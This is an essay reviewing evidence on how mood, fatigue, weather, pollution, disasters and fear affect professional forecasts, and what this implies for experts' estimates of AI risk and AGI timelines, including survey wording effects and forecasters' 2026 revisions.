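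However, the analysts chose the order of their forecasts, and they may have started with the companies they knew most about. To address this, Hirshleifer and colleagues removed all forecasts issued the day after the company announced its earnings, when an analyst might hurry to use the news. They also controlled for the time of day and looked separately at forecasts from before and after noon. The results hardly changed, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out every alternative explanation. Reissuing a forecast can also be sensible. An analyst might first revise her forecasts for companies with some other kind of news and then reissue the rest unchanged, and her later forecasts could be less accurate even if she weren't tired.

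The decline was no steeper in the busy days after earnings announcements, which is also slightly odd if tiredness is the cause. More experienced analysts showed no less of a decline, so experience doesn't seem to give much protection.

Unlike these analysts, the Swedish nurses showed no sign of decision fatigue, but both results could be right if fatigue has a very small effect. The nurses' study had enough data to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the analysts' decline was only about half that by the fifth forecast. The nurses' study is better evidence about cause, because calls reached the nurses in a nearly random order.

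The accuracy score ignores the direction of the error, so it doesn't show whether tired analysts are more pessimistic. It only indicates that their forecasts contain less new information. Investors seem to have noticed, since share prices responded less to revisions an analyst issued after several other forecasts that day.

### Rain and smog

In 2017, the accounting researchers deHaan, Madsen and Piotroski reported on how analysts in different cities responded to the same company's earnings announcement. Since the analysts all had the same announcement, local weather should not have given any of them better information about the company. Madsen said in a University of Minnesota statement (2018) that analysts in rainy, snowy or cloudy places were less likely to issue a report, were slower when they did, and made more pessimistic forecasts of future earnings.

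*The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts* (Elfenbein, 2015), a blog post that quotes an unnamed report, describes a study of 636,000 observations of 5,456 analysts. Bad weather made an analyst 9% to 18% less likely to issue an earnings forecast or a recommendation. Mood may not be the cause, because snow can also close offices and make people late for work. Mood is a more convincing explanation for the pessimism in the analysts' forecasts than for the delays in issuing them, because it is harder to see why a late train would make a forecast gloomier.

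In China, however, Dong, Fisman and colleagues found that the hours of sunshine on the day an analyst visited a company made no detectable difference to her forecasts (*Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias*, 2019). Air pollution that day did affect them, and the researchers suggest that China's severe smog may have masked any effect of the weather.

Companies on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange have to disclose who visits them and when, so Dong and colleagues could match 3,824 earnings forecasts by 726 analysts with the air quality on the day of the visit. They measured optimism as the forecast minus actual earnings, as a percentage of the share price. On average, forecasts were too high by 2.05 points. An increase of one standard deviation in pollution lowered them by about 0.17 points, or only 0.05 standard deviations. Going from clean air to the worst official category of smog lowered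 them by more than a point, or about 0.3 standard deviations. This is about as large as the average effect in experiments that induced fear, but it requires an extreme change in air quality. In some versions of the analysis, the effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

Several rival explanations fit the data poorly:

- **The smog was bad news about the company.** An analyst who sees a smoking chimney might expect fines. But the link between smog and lower forecasts was roughly absent in heavily polluting industries and came from the cleaner ones.
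- **The smog depressed the managers, who then gave gloomier answers.** Executives did not use more negative words when they answered visitors' questions on polluted days.
- **Something else about the city or season was responsible.** Pollution five, seven or ten days before or after the visit did not predict the forecast once the researchers accounted for pollution on the day itself.

The effect was clearest in forecasts that analysts issued within days of the visit, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included forecasts made up to a month later. We would expect this if the cause was a passing mood. Dong and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, because an analyst who learned little from a visit may have waited longer and then based her forecast on something else. Smog could also have physically impaired the analysts' thinking, but it isn't obvious why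 that would make them pessimistic instead of just less accurate.

Analysts with more experience, better past accuracy or a place in a magazine's ranking of star analysts were not clearly less affected by smog, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some protection. Who else was visiting seems to have mattered more. The link between smog and pessimism disappeared when analysts from competing brokerages visited on the same day, but it persisted, and may even have been stronger, when the other visitors were colleagues from the same brokerage. Dong and colleagues regard this finding as speculative because the analysts were not randomly assigned to groups.

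Smog brought the average forecast closer to the truth. We can estimate the improvement with the earlier formula for mean squared error. With an average excess of 2.05 points and a standard deviation of 3.49, the mean squared error is 2.05² + 3.49², or about 16.4. If every forecast fell by 0.17 points and the spread stayed the same, it would be about 15.7, or 4% lower. This doesn't make smog good for forecasting, because analysts who rely on information from a company's managers may have good reasons to publish optimistic figures, as Dong and colleagues point out.

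### Disasters close to home

*Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts* reports that analysts located near a terrorist attack or mass shooting made forecasts that were more pessimistic than the consensus. The effect was stronger for analysts closer to the event and for those in regions with little crime.

Pessimism immediately after an attack could be a response to real information, such as harm to local businesses, or a result of lost working time if people stay away from their offices. Neither explains why the same analysts were also relatively pessimistic around the first and second anniversaries. An anniversary brings back memories of the attack, and perhaps some of the fear, but provides little new information about next year's profits. This is some of the best field evidence that feelings or memories can alter professional forecasts. However, it only shows that the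 forecasts were lower, and a forecast below the consensus may be more or less accurate.

Bourveau and Law (2021), in *Do Disruptive Life Events Affect How Analysts Assess Risk?*, dealt with local information more directly. They studied analysts whose offices were in US states struck by hurricanes between 1996 and 2009, but looked only at forecasts for companies that the hurricanes had not affected. They compared changes in these forecasts with changes over the same period in forecasts by analysts in other states. Analysts in the affected states became less optimistic, especially if they had never experienced a hurricane there before. Superstorm Sandy in 2012 had a similar effect.

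*Analysts in the eye of the storm see clouds on the horizon*, a short summary of this research, states that differences in effort don't explain the result and that the effect mostly wore off within two years. That is a long time for a mood to last, and Bourveau and Law instead suggest that the hurricane was easy to remember and made other disasters seem more likely, which is the availability heuristic again.

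It is also possible that these analysts learned something. An analyst living through her first disaster might realize that she had been ignoring unlikely dangers to every company she follows, and reasonably lower all her forecasts. This would explain why first-timers reacted most. But we would expect the effect of a sound lesson to last, and the analysts gradually returned to their old optimism.

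Findings on accuracy after disasters conflict. Temple University's *Climatic Disasters and Distracted Analysts* (2025) describes research by Mao and colleagues on 30,270 forecasts by 2,280 analysts around 22 American disasters. Analysts in the area were less accurate in the three months after a disaster. They published as many forecasts as before by restating old ones, as the analysts with many forecasts in a day also did. Temple University attributes the decline to distraction rather than a lack of resources, and an analyst can be distracted by damage to her home, for example, without being frightened or sad.

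Faralli found the opposite among 1,231 analysts who followed 2,770 companies. The analysts became more accurate after experiencing extreme weather, which Faralli interprets as an effect of information, not mood. Both findings could be true, since a disaster may distract an analyst for a few months and also teach her about weather risks she had underestimated.

### Imagining a market crash

Researchers can't choose which analysts live through a hurricane, but they can ask some of them to imagine a disaster. In 2015, Cohn and colleagues published an experiment in which financial professionals imagined either a stock market crash or a boom. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, describe the method and several attempts to repeat it. Participants saw a chart of a rising or falling market and answered questions about how they would invest. Psychologists call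 this *priming*, using a cue to bring something to mind so that it influences a later decision.

The professionals then decided how much of 200 Swiss francs to put into a risky investment, with one in five playing for real money. The investment paid two and a half times the stake if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. In one version, they could work out from a picture of coloured balls that the chance of success was 50%. Those who had imagined a crash invested 0.42 standard deviations less than those who had imagined a boom. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the boom group would invest more about 62% of the time. Cohn and colleagues concluded that fear caused the difference.

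Others have had trouble repeating this. König-Kersting and Trautmann found no effect when they gave students the same task, and Newell and Shaw found little or none in three experiments with students. Alempaki and colleagues then ran four experiments with 1,939 online workers. In the first, they used Cohn's method with small changes and found no effect on investment, but the priming didn't produce much emotion, so this was a poor test of whether fear makes people cautious. In the other three, they changed the priming task to frighten people more, but still found no systematic effect on risk taking, whether or not the priming had changed how people felt.

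These experiments were large enough to detect an effect of the original size. According to Alempaki and colleagues, 246 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting it, and even their first experiment had 294. They did find that when the priming changed people's general mood, those who felt better took more risk, but fear in particular did not seem to make people cautious.

The original result may have been a fluke, an overestimate of a real effect, or specific to people who invest for a living. An earlier study by Gilad and Kliger gives some support to the last possibility, because short stories about risk influenced financial professionals more strongly than students. None of the failed replications described here tested professionals, so they can't show that Cohn and colleagues were wrong about professionals. If their finding was right, expertise could make people *more* susceptible,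 at least when the feeling concerns their own field.

The dispute is about risk preference, so even if it were settled, we still wouldn't know whether imagining a catastrophe would change an AI expert's estimate of the risk.

### From company profits to AI catastrophe

The effect of mood on stock analysts is small, but it could be larger or smaller in other professional forecasters, who work under quite different conditions. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and people in forecasting tournaments practise giving probabilities and get scores for them. An intelligence analyst may wait years for an answer, or never get one, which is closer to the position of someone estimating AI risk.

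The results are also hard to apply to AI because analysts forecast earnings as amounts of money, while estimates of AI risk are probabilities. We can't convert a fall of 0.17% of the share price into a shift in log-odds, so we can't use the studies of analysts to work out how many percentage points smog would add to an estimate of 25%. We can use them to estimate the direction of the shift, since gloomy circumstances generally went with lower expectations, and its rough size in standard deviations.

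The most obvious difference is that analysts get feedback every year on how wrong they were, whereas nobody can score an estimate of extinction by 2100. But feedback probably does little to help an analyst notice how her moods affect her forecasts. If dull weather shifted them by 0.05 standard deviations, she would need to compare thousands of forecasts from dull and sunny days to see it. Feedback is much better at correcting large errors. An analyst who is badly wrong about a company will find out within a year, while an AI expert whose estimate is five times too high or too low may never find out.

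Estimates of AI catastrophe also involve far more guesswork than financial forecasts. Analysts start from published accounts and past profits, and in the Chinese study smog still affected their long-term forecasts more than their short-term ones. If this pattern extends beyond finance, mood could have a considerable effect on forecasts for 2100. But the study's forecasts looked only a few years ahead, so applying the pattern to 2100 is a big extrapolation.

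On the other hand, an AI expert can often repeat an estimate she has given before, just as a tired analyst can reissue last month's forecast. Repeating it keeps her mood from affecting the number, but also leaves out any news she should have taken into account. When a survey question is new to her, she has no earlier estimate to repeat, and her feelings that day probably influence her answer more.

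## Do emotions change when people expect an event to happen?

Strong feelings can make a future event feel closer, but there is hardly any evidence that they change the date people give for it. Most of the studies above asked whether something would happen, or how much a company would earn by a fixed date, while a timeline estimate predicts when something will happen. If fear raises an expert's probability that AGI arrives in any given year, it should also make her predicted date earlier, by an amount we can calculate. But rewording the question can change the date by more than that. And when several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, they had new measurements to justify the change.

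### Feeling close and being soon

A researcher who expects AGI in 2033 may feel that 2033 is close or that it is a long way off. She could give the same date either way, so experiments have to measure how distant the date feels separately from the date itself.

In one of six experiments in *Feeling Close* (Van Boven, Kane and colleagues, 2010), 84 students thought of an event in the next three months that they were either looking forward to or dreading. They described it emotionally or in a detached way, then rated how far away it felt, from 1 ("feels like tomorrow") to 9 ("feels very far away"). Students who wrote emotionally rated the event as closer, averaging 5.5 instead of 6.7 for pleasant events and 3.9 instead of 5.1 for unpleasant ones. Stronger emotion therefore seems to make an event feel closer, whether the emotion is good or bad. If the same is true of AGI, it will feel closer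 both to a researcher who can't wait for it and to one who dreads it.

These students had estimated the number of days until the event before they wrote about it, so the experiment couldn't show whether emotion changes the date people give. Another of the six experiments tested this better. Fifty students learned that in 15 minutes some of them would dance alone to "Whip It" in front of the others. The experimenters chose the dancers at random. The dancers had stronger negative feelings than the students who would watch, and rated the dancing as closer (3.6 compared with 4.9 on a ten-point scale). But when the experimenters asked how many minutes remained, the two groups' answers did not reliably differ.

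This suggests that an event can feel closer to people even if they don't expect it to happen sooner. But the finding is weak evidence about AI, because the students knew when the dancing would start and only had to keep track of the time. Experts don't know when AGI will arrive, so an expert who feels that it is close has much less information to check that feeling against.

In a further experiment, 24 students listened to whale songs while they waited to dance. The experimenters told some students that the songs might make them anxious, and told the others that the songs had no effect on mental performance. Among students told the songs had no effect, those with stronger feelings rated the dance as closer (*r* = −0.82). This link disappeared among students told the songs might make them anxious. People apparently treat a strong feeling as a sign that an event is close unless they can blame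 the feeling on something else, much as they may treat unease as a sign of danger. With only 24 students, however, the sizes of these correlations are very uncertain.

Anxiety may also affect how long a waiting period seems. According to *Time and Emotion During Lockdown and the Covid-19 Epidemic*, more anxious people felt that time passed slightly more slowly during lockdown (*r* = 0.13). So an anxious person may feel both that an event is close and that the wait for it is long, and we can't infer the date she would give from either feeling.

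### Predicting when a task will be finished

Some researchers have studied the times people predict, but mostly for people's own tasks. Among 198 psychology students, the more anxious ones predicted they would need more time to read a passage. Morrissey (2019), in *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, found no relationship between predicted completion times and depression or intolerance of uncertainty. People did predict shorter times after doing a task they could control, but their predictions were unrelated to how much control they felt.

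Even if anxious people always predicted longer times, we couldn't assume they would give later dates for AI. A pessimist expects to finish her own work late but may expect a catastrophe early. Her date for AGI could be later or earlier depending on whether she sees it as an achievement researchers are struggling towards or a disaster they are failing to prevent.

No known experiment has changed people's mood and then asked them when an event in the outside world would happen. The closest evidence is the survey after the attacks of September 2001, in which frightened people gave higher probabilities than angry people for events in the next 12 months. A probability for a fixed period implies something about timing, so we can at least calculate how such a shift would change an estimated date.

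### Turning a probability into a date

Suppose an expert thinks that AGI has the same probability *p* of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her probability that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Her median date is the point at which this falls to one half:

median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a yearly chance of 10%, the median wait is 6.6 years. If fear adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the yearly chance, the chance becomes 13% and the median wait 5.0 years. The same shift has these effects from other starting points:

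| Yearly chance | After adding 0.3 in log-odds | Median wait before | Median wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7% | 34.3 years | 25.5 years |
| 10% | 13% | 6.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 30% | 37% | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |

In each case, the expected wait for AGI shrinks by roughly a quarter. That is almost nine years for someone who thinks AGI is a generation away, but only about five months for someone who expects it within two years. The same emotional shift could therefore be obvious in one expert's timeline and too small to notice in another's.

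One of the calculation's two strong assumptions is that the yearly chance is constant. Many forecasters think it will rise as AI improves, which makes the median date less sensitive to a shift in the log-odds. For example, if the chance is 2% in the first year and doubles every year, the median wait is about 5.0 years. Adding 0.3 to each year's log-odds shortens it only to about 4.6 years.

The other assumption is that fear acts on the yearly chance of AGI. If experts have to estimate the probability of AGI by a particular date, fear might act on that probability instead. The expert who started with a 10% yearly chance gives a 50% chance of AGI within 6.6 years. Adding 0.3 to the log-odds of that answer raises it to 57%, which implies a median wait of 5.3 years, compared with 5.0 years if fear acts on the yearly chance. If she has to name a year, she may not think about probabilities at all.

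### The effect of wording

Experts' timelines also depend on the wording of the question, and researchers have measured this effect on AI experts themselves. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), randomly gave each person one of two versions of its timing questions. One version asked for the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The other asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

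Respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. The two versions should give the same result, since someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 found a difference in the same direction. In the constant-chance model, moving from 34 years to 17 takes a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds, more than twice the example of 0.3. The 17-year gap is also larger than the change over a year of rapid AI progress. Between the 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey, after it, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

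Another change in wording had an even larger effect. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differed so much. Respondents who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have reminded them of practical difficulties.

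*Backward planning* offers some support for that guess in four experiments on people's own tasks. People who planned backward from the finish predicted they would finish later than those who planned forward, possibly because they noticed more obstacles. An AI expert who works backward from AGI may likewise give a later date than one who extends a trend line, regardless of mood.

However, it doesn't always matter whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain. They used both versions of the question, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and found no significant difference between the versions (*p* = 0.88).

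The unadjusted answers were less consistent. Among researchers asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 70% chance by 2100, while among those asked for years, the median date for a 90% chance was 2100. The second group couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. The survey also asked about a different kind of event. Researchers can extrapolate AI's performance on tasks from past progress, but nobody has measured a trend in AI consciousness, so we shouldn't expect the same wording to affect both questions in the same way.

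### The revisions of November 2026

In early November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how quickly AI was improving at the AI company Anthropic. According to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration by helping with the research.

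Several forecasters responded quickly to METR's report. The day after it came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Four days later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revised its timelines for an AI that could fully replace the best human AI researchers. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

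At the same time, the AI Futures Project called for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development, and Mowshowitz wrote, "We are running out of time." This alarm may have shortened the timelines, since fear tends to raise probability estimates and staff at AI companies are reportedly distressed.

But the forecasters gave another reason for the AI Futures Project's revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest single source of evidence for it. They calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Seeing something so unlikely under their model gave them good reason to change their forecasts.

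By its own account, the group also based its earlier revisions on data. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. A gradual build-up of dread would not easily explain why the timelines barely moved in August and then jumped in November. A sudden fright could explain it, but the obvious cause would have been METR's report, which also contained relevant evidence.

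Forecasters' alarm doesn't show that emotion changed their timelines. If a doctor tells a patient that he has a year to live, the news causes both his fear and his expectation of dying sooner. Shorter timelines can also cause alarm. A shared shift in emotion would make many forecasters change their timelines together, but so would reading the same report.

The size of the revision is more informative. Kokotajlo's median had been a little over two years away, and the new median was at most a little over one year away. In the constant-chance model, that requires a shift of at least 0.8 in log-odds, and the other authors had started from later dates. Alarm could explain part of this, but it would need to have a strong effect to explain all of it.

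The group's final judgment, that the AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, is consistent with its calculations. Simple extrapolations put the arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of the group's full model gave a median of February 2027. This leaves no obvious discrepancy for emotion to explain. But people chose the methods and decided how much to trust them, and alarm could have affected those choices. The group also published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that its modelling might contain errors, although it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

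Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also took METR's findings seriously and agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also thought that many of the revisions were overdue, because the evidence had been available for months. If so, a forecaster could have changed an estimate by more than that week's news justified and still made it more reasonable. Alarm might have helped by making people look again at evidence they had neglected.

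## What is known about the emotional state of people who estimate AI risk?

Many people who work on AI risk feel burnt out, worry a lot or have trouble switching off from work, and some staff at AI companies are reportedly frightened. But no known study has tracked the emotional state of AI experts while they gave estimates, so we can't tell whether worried experts give higher risk estimates than calm ones. Even if they do, worry may not be the cause.

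### A survey of people who work on large risks

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on problems such as existential risk, AI and animal welfare. He described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers in these fields. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. They were mostly aged 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field.

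Of these respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 54% felt anxiety or worry related to their work. Fifty-two percent said such problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Wake and colleagues found a weaker link between fear and risk judgments among healthy people than among anxiety patients. If AI experts resemble these respondents, the finding for healthy people is a better guide to them.

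The percentages are rough. Even if the sample had been random, at this size the 54% could be off by 9 to 13 points either way, and people who find the work hard may have been more likely to respond. If worried people were twice as likely to respond as others, a true figure of 37% would appear as 54%. The sample also mixed people who work on AI with people who work on factory farming, who may worry about different things. Respondents described their working lives in general, so we can't infer how many experts are anxious while making a forecast.

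The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, also spoke to therapists who treat people working on existential risk. Some of their clients feel a constant, low-level sense of emergency and compulsively check the news. These clients could then be basing their risk estimates on an unrepresentative sample of the news.

A smaller survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. About 72% felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes, and 83% at least sometimes had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure. These questions were about pursuing a career in AI safety, not about AI itself.

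### Reports of fear

Journalists have found more direct signs of fear about AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic, some over ethical concerns. Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Coxon then told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

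Later that month, the Financial Times reported that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave or received counselling for psychological difficulties. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) summarises the report in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). Four people familiar with the matter mentioned intense testing before each new model's release and how unexpectedly fast AI was spreading and improving.

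These reports show that some people close to the technology are in distress, but not how many. People who resign in protest are probably not typical of their colleagues, and "several" staff could be a small or large share of an institute.

Coxon's resignation could also have caused a shared shift. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after Coxon announced the resignation in a viral post. Many experts probably read the alarming post that week. But the post was also evidence about the risk, since someone who had worked inside two leading AI companies thought the danger was serious enough to quit.

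### Worry about AI or worry about work

Some of the strain may have little to do with AI. One reader of Greenberg's results compared them with figures for early-career academics, which a chatbot had helped to find:

| | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 54% | 17–39% |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling secretly not good enough) | 60% | 42% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% |
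| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24–27% |
| Considered leaving | 45% | 51% |

We can't tell from the table which group is worse off. The academic figures come from several studies, and some count only people with serious symptoms. Greenberg's last figure also includes people who had considered cutting back. But it makes sense to ask whether long hours, competition and insecure jobs cause much of the strain in both groups.

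Another reader objected that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar levels of distress in the two fields would suggest that the subject itself is a burden. The first reader replied that many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. One projection for 2026 has 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places, many of them short or part-time. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, according to an estimate that is probably too low.

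How much an expert's anxiety should make us doubt their estimate depends on its source. If anxiety about an expiring fellowship raises a researcher's estimate of AI risk, it distorts the estimate. It is harder to tell whether anxiety about AI itself does the same. So if the strain comes mostly from ordinary career problems, we may have less reason to worry about how the subject affects the people who study it, but we have no less reason to doubt their estimates.

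People can also worry about AI for reasons other than catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that being good at writing code was like a part of his identity, and described his shock at realizing that AI would do it better. This kind of loss could upset even a programmer who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

### The nearest evidence on estimates

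Three studies come closer to linking feelings with views on AI risk, though none of them measured both in experts.

Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans about AI and their own personalities. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. These details are from Hedrih (2026), *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

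This fits the earlier finding that people high in trait anxiety expect more bad events. But agreement with a statement that begins "I worry" partly measures worry itself. If two people both put the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, the more neurotic one would probably agree more strongly that she worries about it. The study therefore can't show that neurotic people think a takeover is more likely.

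The Harvard event study did ask for probabilities. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who filled in the survey both before and after. The mean estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about 0.26 in log-odds. The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it):

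| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares didn't measure anyone's mood, so their result doesn't show that expertise protects people from being frightened into a higher estimate. The fall among experts came from only two people and could easily be chance. The experts had also probably heard the arguments before, so the talk gave them little new information and little new to fear.

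The survey could also have missed small changes, because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. Someone who moved from 25% to 31% would have ticked "20–40%" both times.

The audience's confidence in their estimates rose slightly too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had learned something. The increase is also weak evidence against fear as the main cause, since fear usually comes with uncertainty. But people may feel more confident after hearing about any subject for an hour, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

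The third study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), offers a different explanation for the disagreement. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. The respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. A third of all respondents had either never heard of the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or had only heard of it.

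Learning about AI safety may make experts more concerned, or concerned experts may read more about it. Either way, researchers testing whether anxious experts give higher estimates will have to compare experts with similar knowledge of the subject.

### Four explanations

Suppose a future survey finds that the most worried experts give the highest estimates. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something that researchers could look for:

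| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Worry raises estimates | If an expert becomes calmer without learning anything new, her estimate falls |
| High estimates cause worry | Her estimate rises first, and her mood worsens afterwards |
| The same evidence causes both | Among experts who have seen the same evidence, the link mostly disappears |
| Worried people enter the field | New recruits are already more anxious than their peers before they study the subject |

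Experiments on fear support the idea that worry raises estimates of risk, but the effect is too small to explain the largest disagreements. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. The average experiment that induced fear shifted judgments by about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if every safety researcher were frightened and every academic calm, an effect of that size would explain only about a fifth of the gap. Years of fear about AI itself might have a larger effect than a film clip, but no one has measured it.

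**High estimates cause worry.** Anyone who concludes that humanity has a one-in-four chance of going extinct has a good reason to be upset. Good news should then bring relief, and it did for one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Commenting on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an online essay from 2025, this forecaster described moving the expected date of AGI about a year later and said it had been "really nice, psychologically, to have timelines that are lengthening again". But Pham's word "finally" suggests that a person can know about a danger for some time before feeling it.

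Therapists often ask anxious patients to consider the evidence for and against their fear. Greenberg noted that this helps if the fear is unrealistic, but does little for someone who has already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real.

**The same evidence can affect both mood and risk estimates.** A tester who watches a new model do something dangerous may be frightened and may also raise her estimate because of what she saw. Her colleague in another department, who saw nothing, is calmer and more optimistic. The two differ in mood and in their estimates, but neither difference necessarily caused the other. This may apply to staff at AI companies, who see models before the public does.

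Greenberg, who admits to having a "worrier brain", thinks constant worry is especially common among people who work on these topics because the topics are so important. Worriers may also be more likely to choose such work. Once in the field, they learn the arguments for taking the risk seriously, which raise their estimates. They would then be more anxious than outsiders and more pessimistic about AI even if anxiety had no effect on their reasoning.

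Within the field, however, this kind of selection could have the opposite effect. If some people join because they worry about everything and others because the evidence convinced them, the worriers may have the lower estimates. A survey of safety researchers alone could therefore find no link between worry and estimates, or a negative one, even if worry raises estimates somewhat.

Worry may raise estimates of AI risk while higher estimates also cause worry, but the two are unlikely to keep driving each other up without limit. Suppose that some news raises an expert's estimate by one standard deviation, and that this raises her worry by half a standard deviation. If worry affects estimates as strongly as the average correlation of 0.17 suggests, her estimate rises by a further 0.085 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.17). That causes a little more worry, which raises her estimate again, but by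 less each time. The total rise is 1/(1 − 0.085), or about 1.09 standard deviations, which is only 9% more than the rise caused by the news alone. This calculation leaves out the possibility that worried people also frighten one another.

### The argument that fear drives the focus on doom

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written by a former insider under the pen name Valentine, argues that people's emotional state affects their estimates of AI risk. Valentine is Michael Smith, who co-founded CFAR, an organisation that taught reasoning skills to people interested in AI risk, among others. He writes partly from experience, having realised in 2020 that fear of the end of the world had become "like an addictive drug".

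Valentine begins with earlier fears that proved exaggerated, such as the millennium bug and the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. Valentine grants that AI poses a real danger and that some of the reasoning about it is sound, but the desperate tone of the discussion seems to Valentine to have another source. Perhaps many people in the community carry distress from early childhood, and talking about doom gets them sympathy without healing that distress. Valentine doesn't insist on the childhood explanation, and makes the more general claim that frightening ideas spread because they are frightening. If so, the community's alarm would keep growing whether or not the danger grew.

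Other readers suggested different emotional motives. One thought that sharing a dire belief gives people a sense of community. Another said that if the world is about to end, people no longer have to do everyday chores.

Several readers objected that a person's fear doesn't make their argument less sound. One said that whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence we can't control doesn't depend on whether the scientists who warn about it were held as babies. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the *genetic fallacy*.

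We can check an expert's arguments ourselves, so her emotional state doesn't matter when we judge them. But a risk estimate is partly testimony. When an expert says the risk is 30%, we usually can't retrace how she got there, so we have to rely on her judgment, and anything that affects her judgment is relevant.

Suppose a calm expert gives a high estimate 80% of the time when the evidence for danger is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. Her high estimate is four times as likely when the evidence is strong. Suppose fear raises another expert's estimates, so that she gives a high one 90% of the time when the evidence is strong and 45% of the time when it is weak. The frightened expert's high estimate is only twice as likely when the evidence is strong, so it should persuade us less, but it is still evidence of danger. A low estimate from her should reassure us slightly more than one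 from the calm expert.

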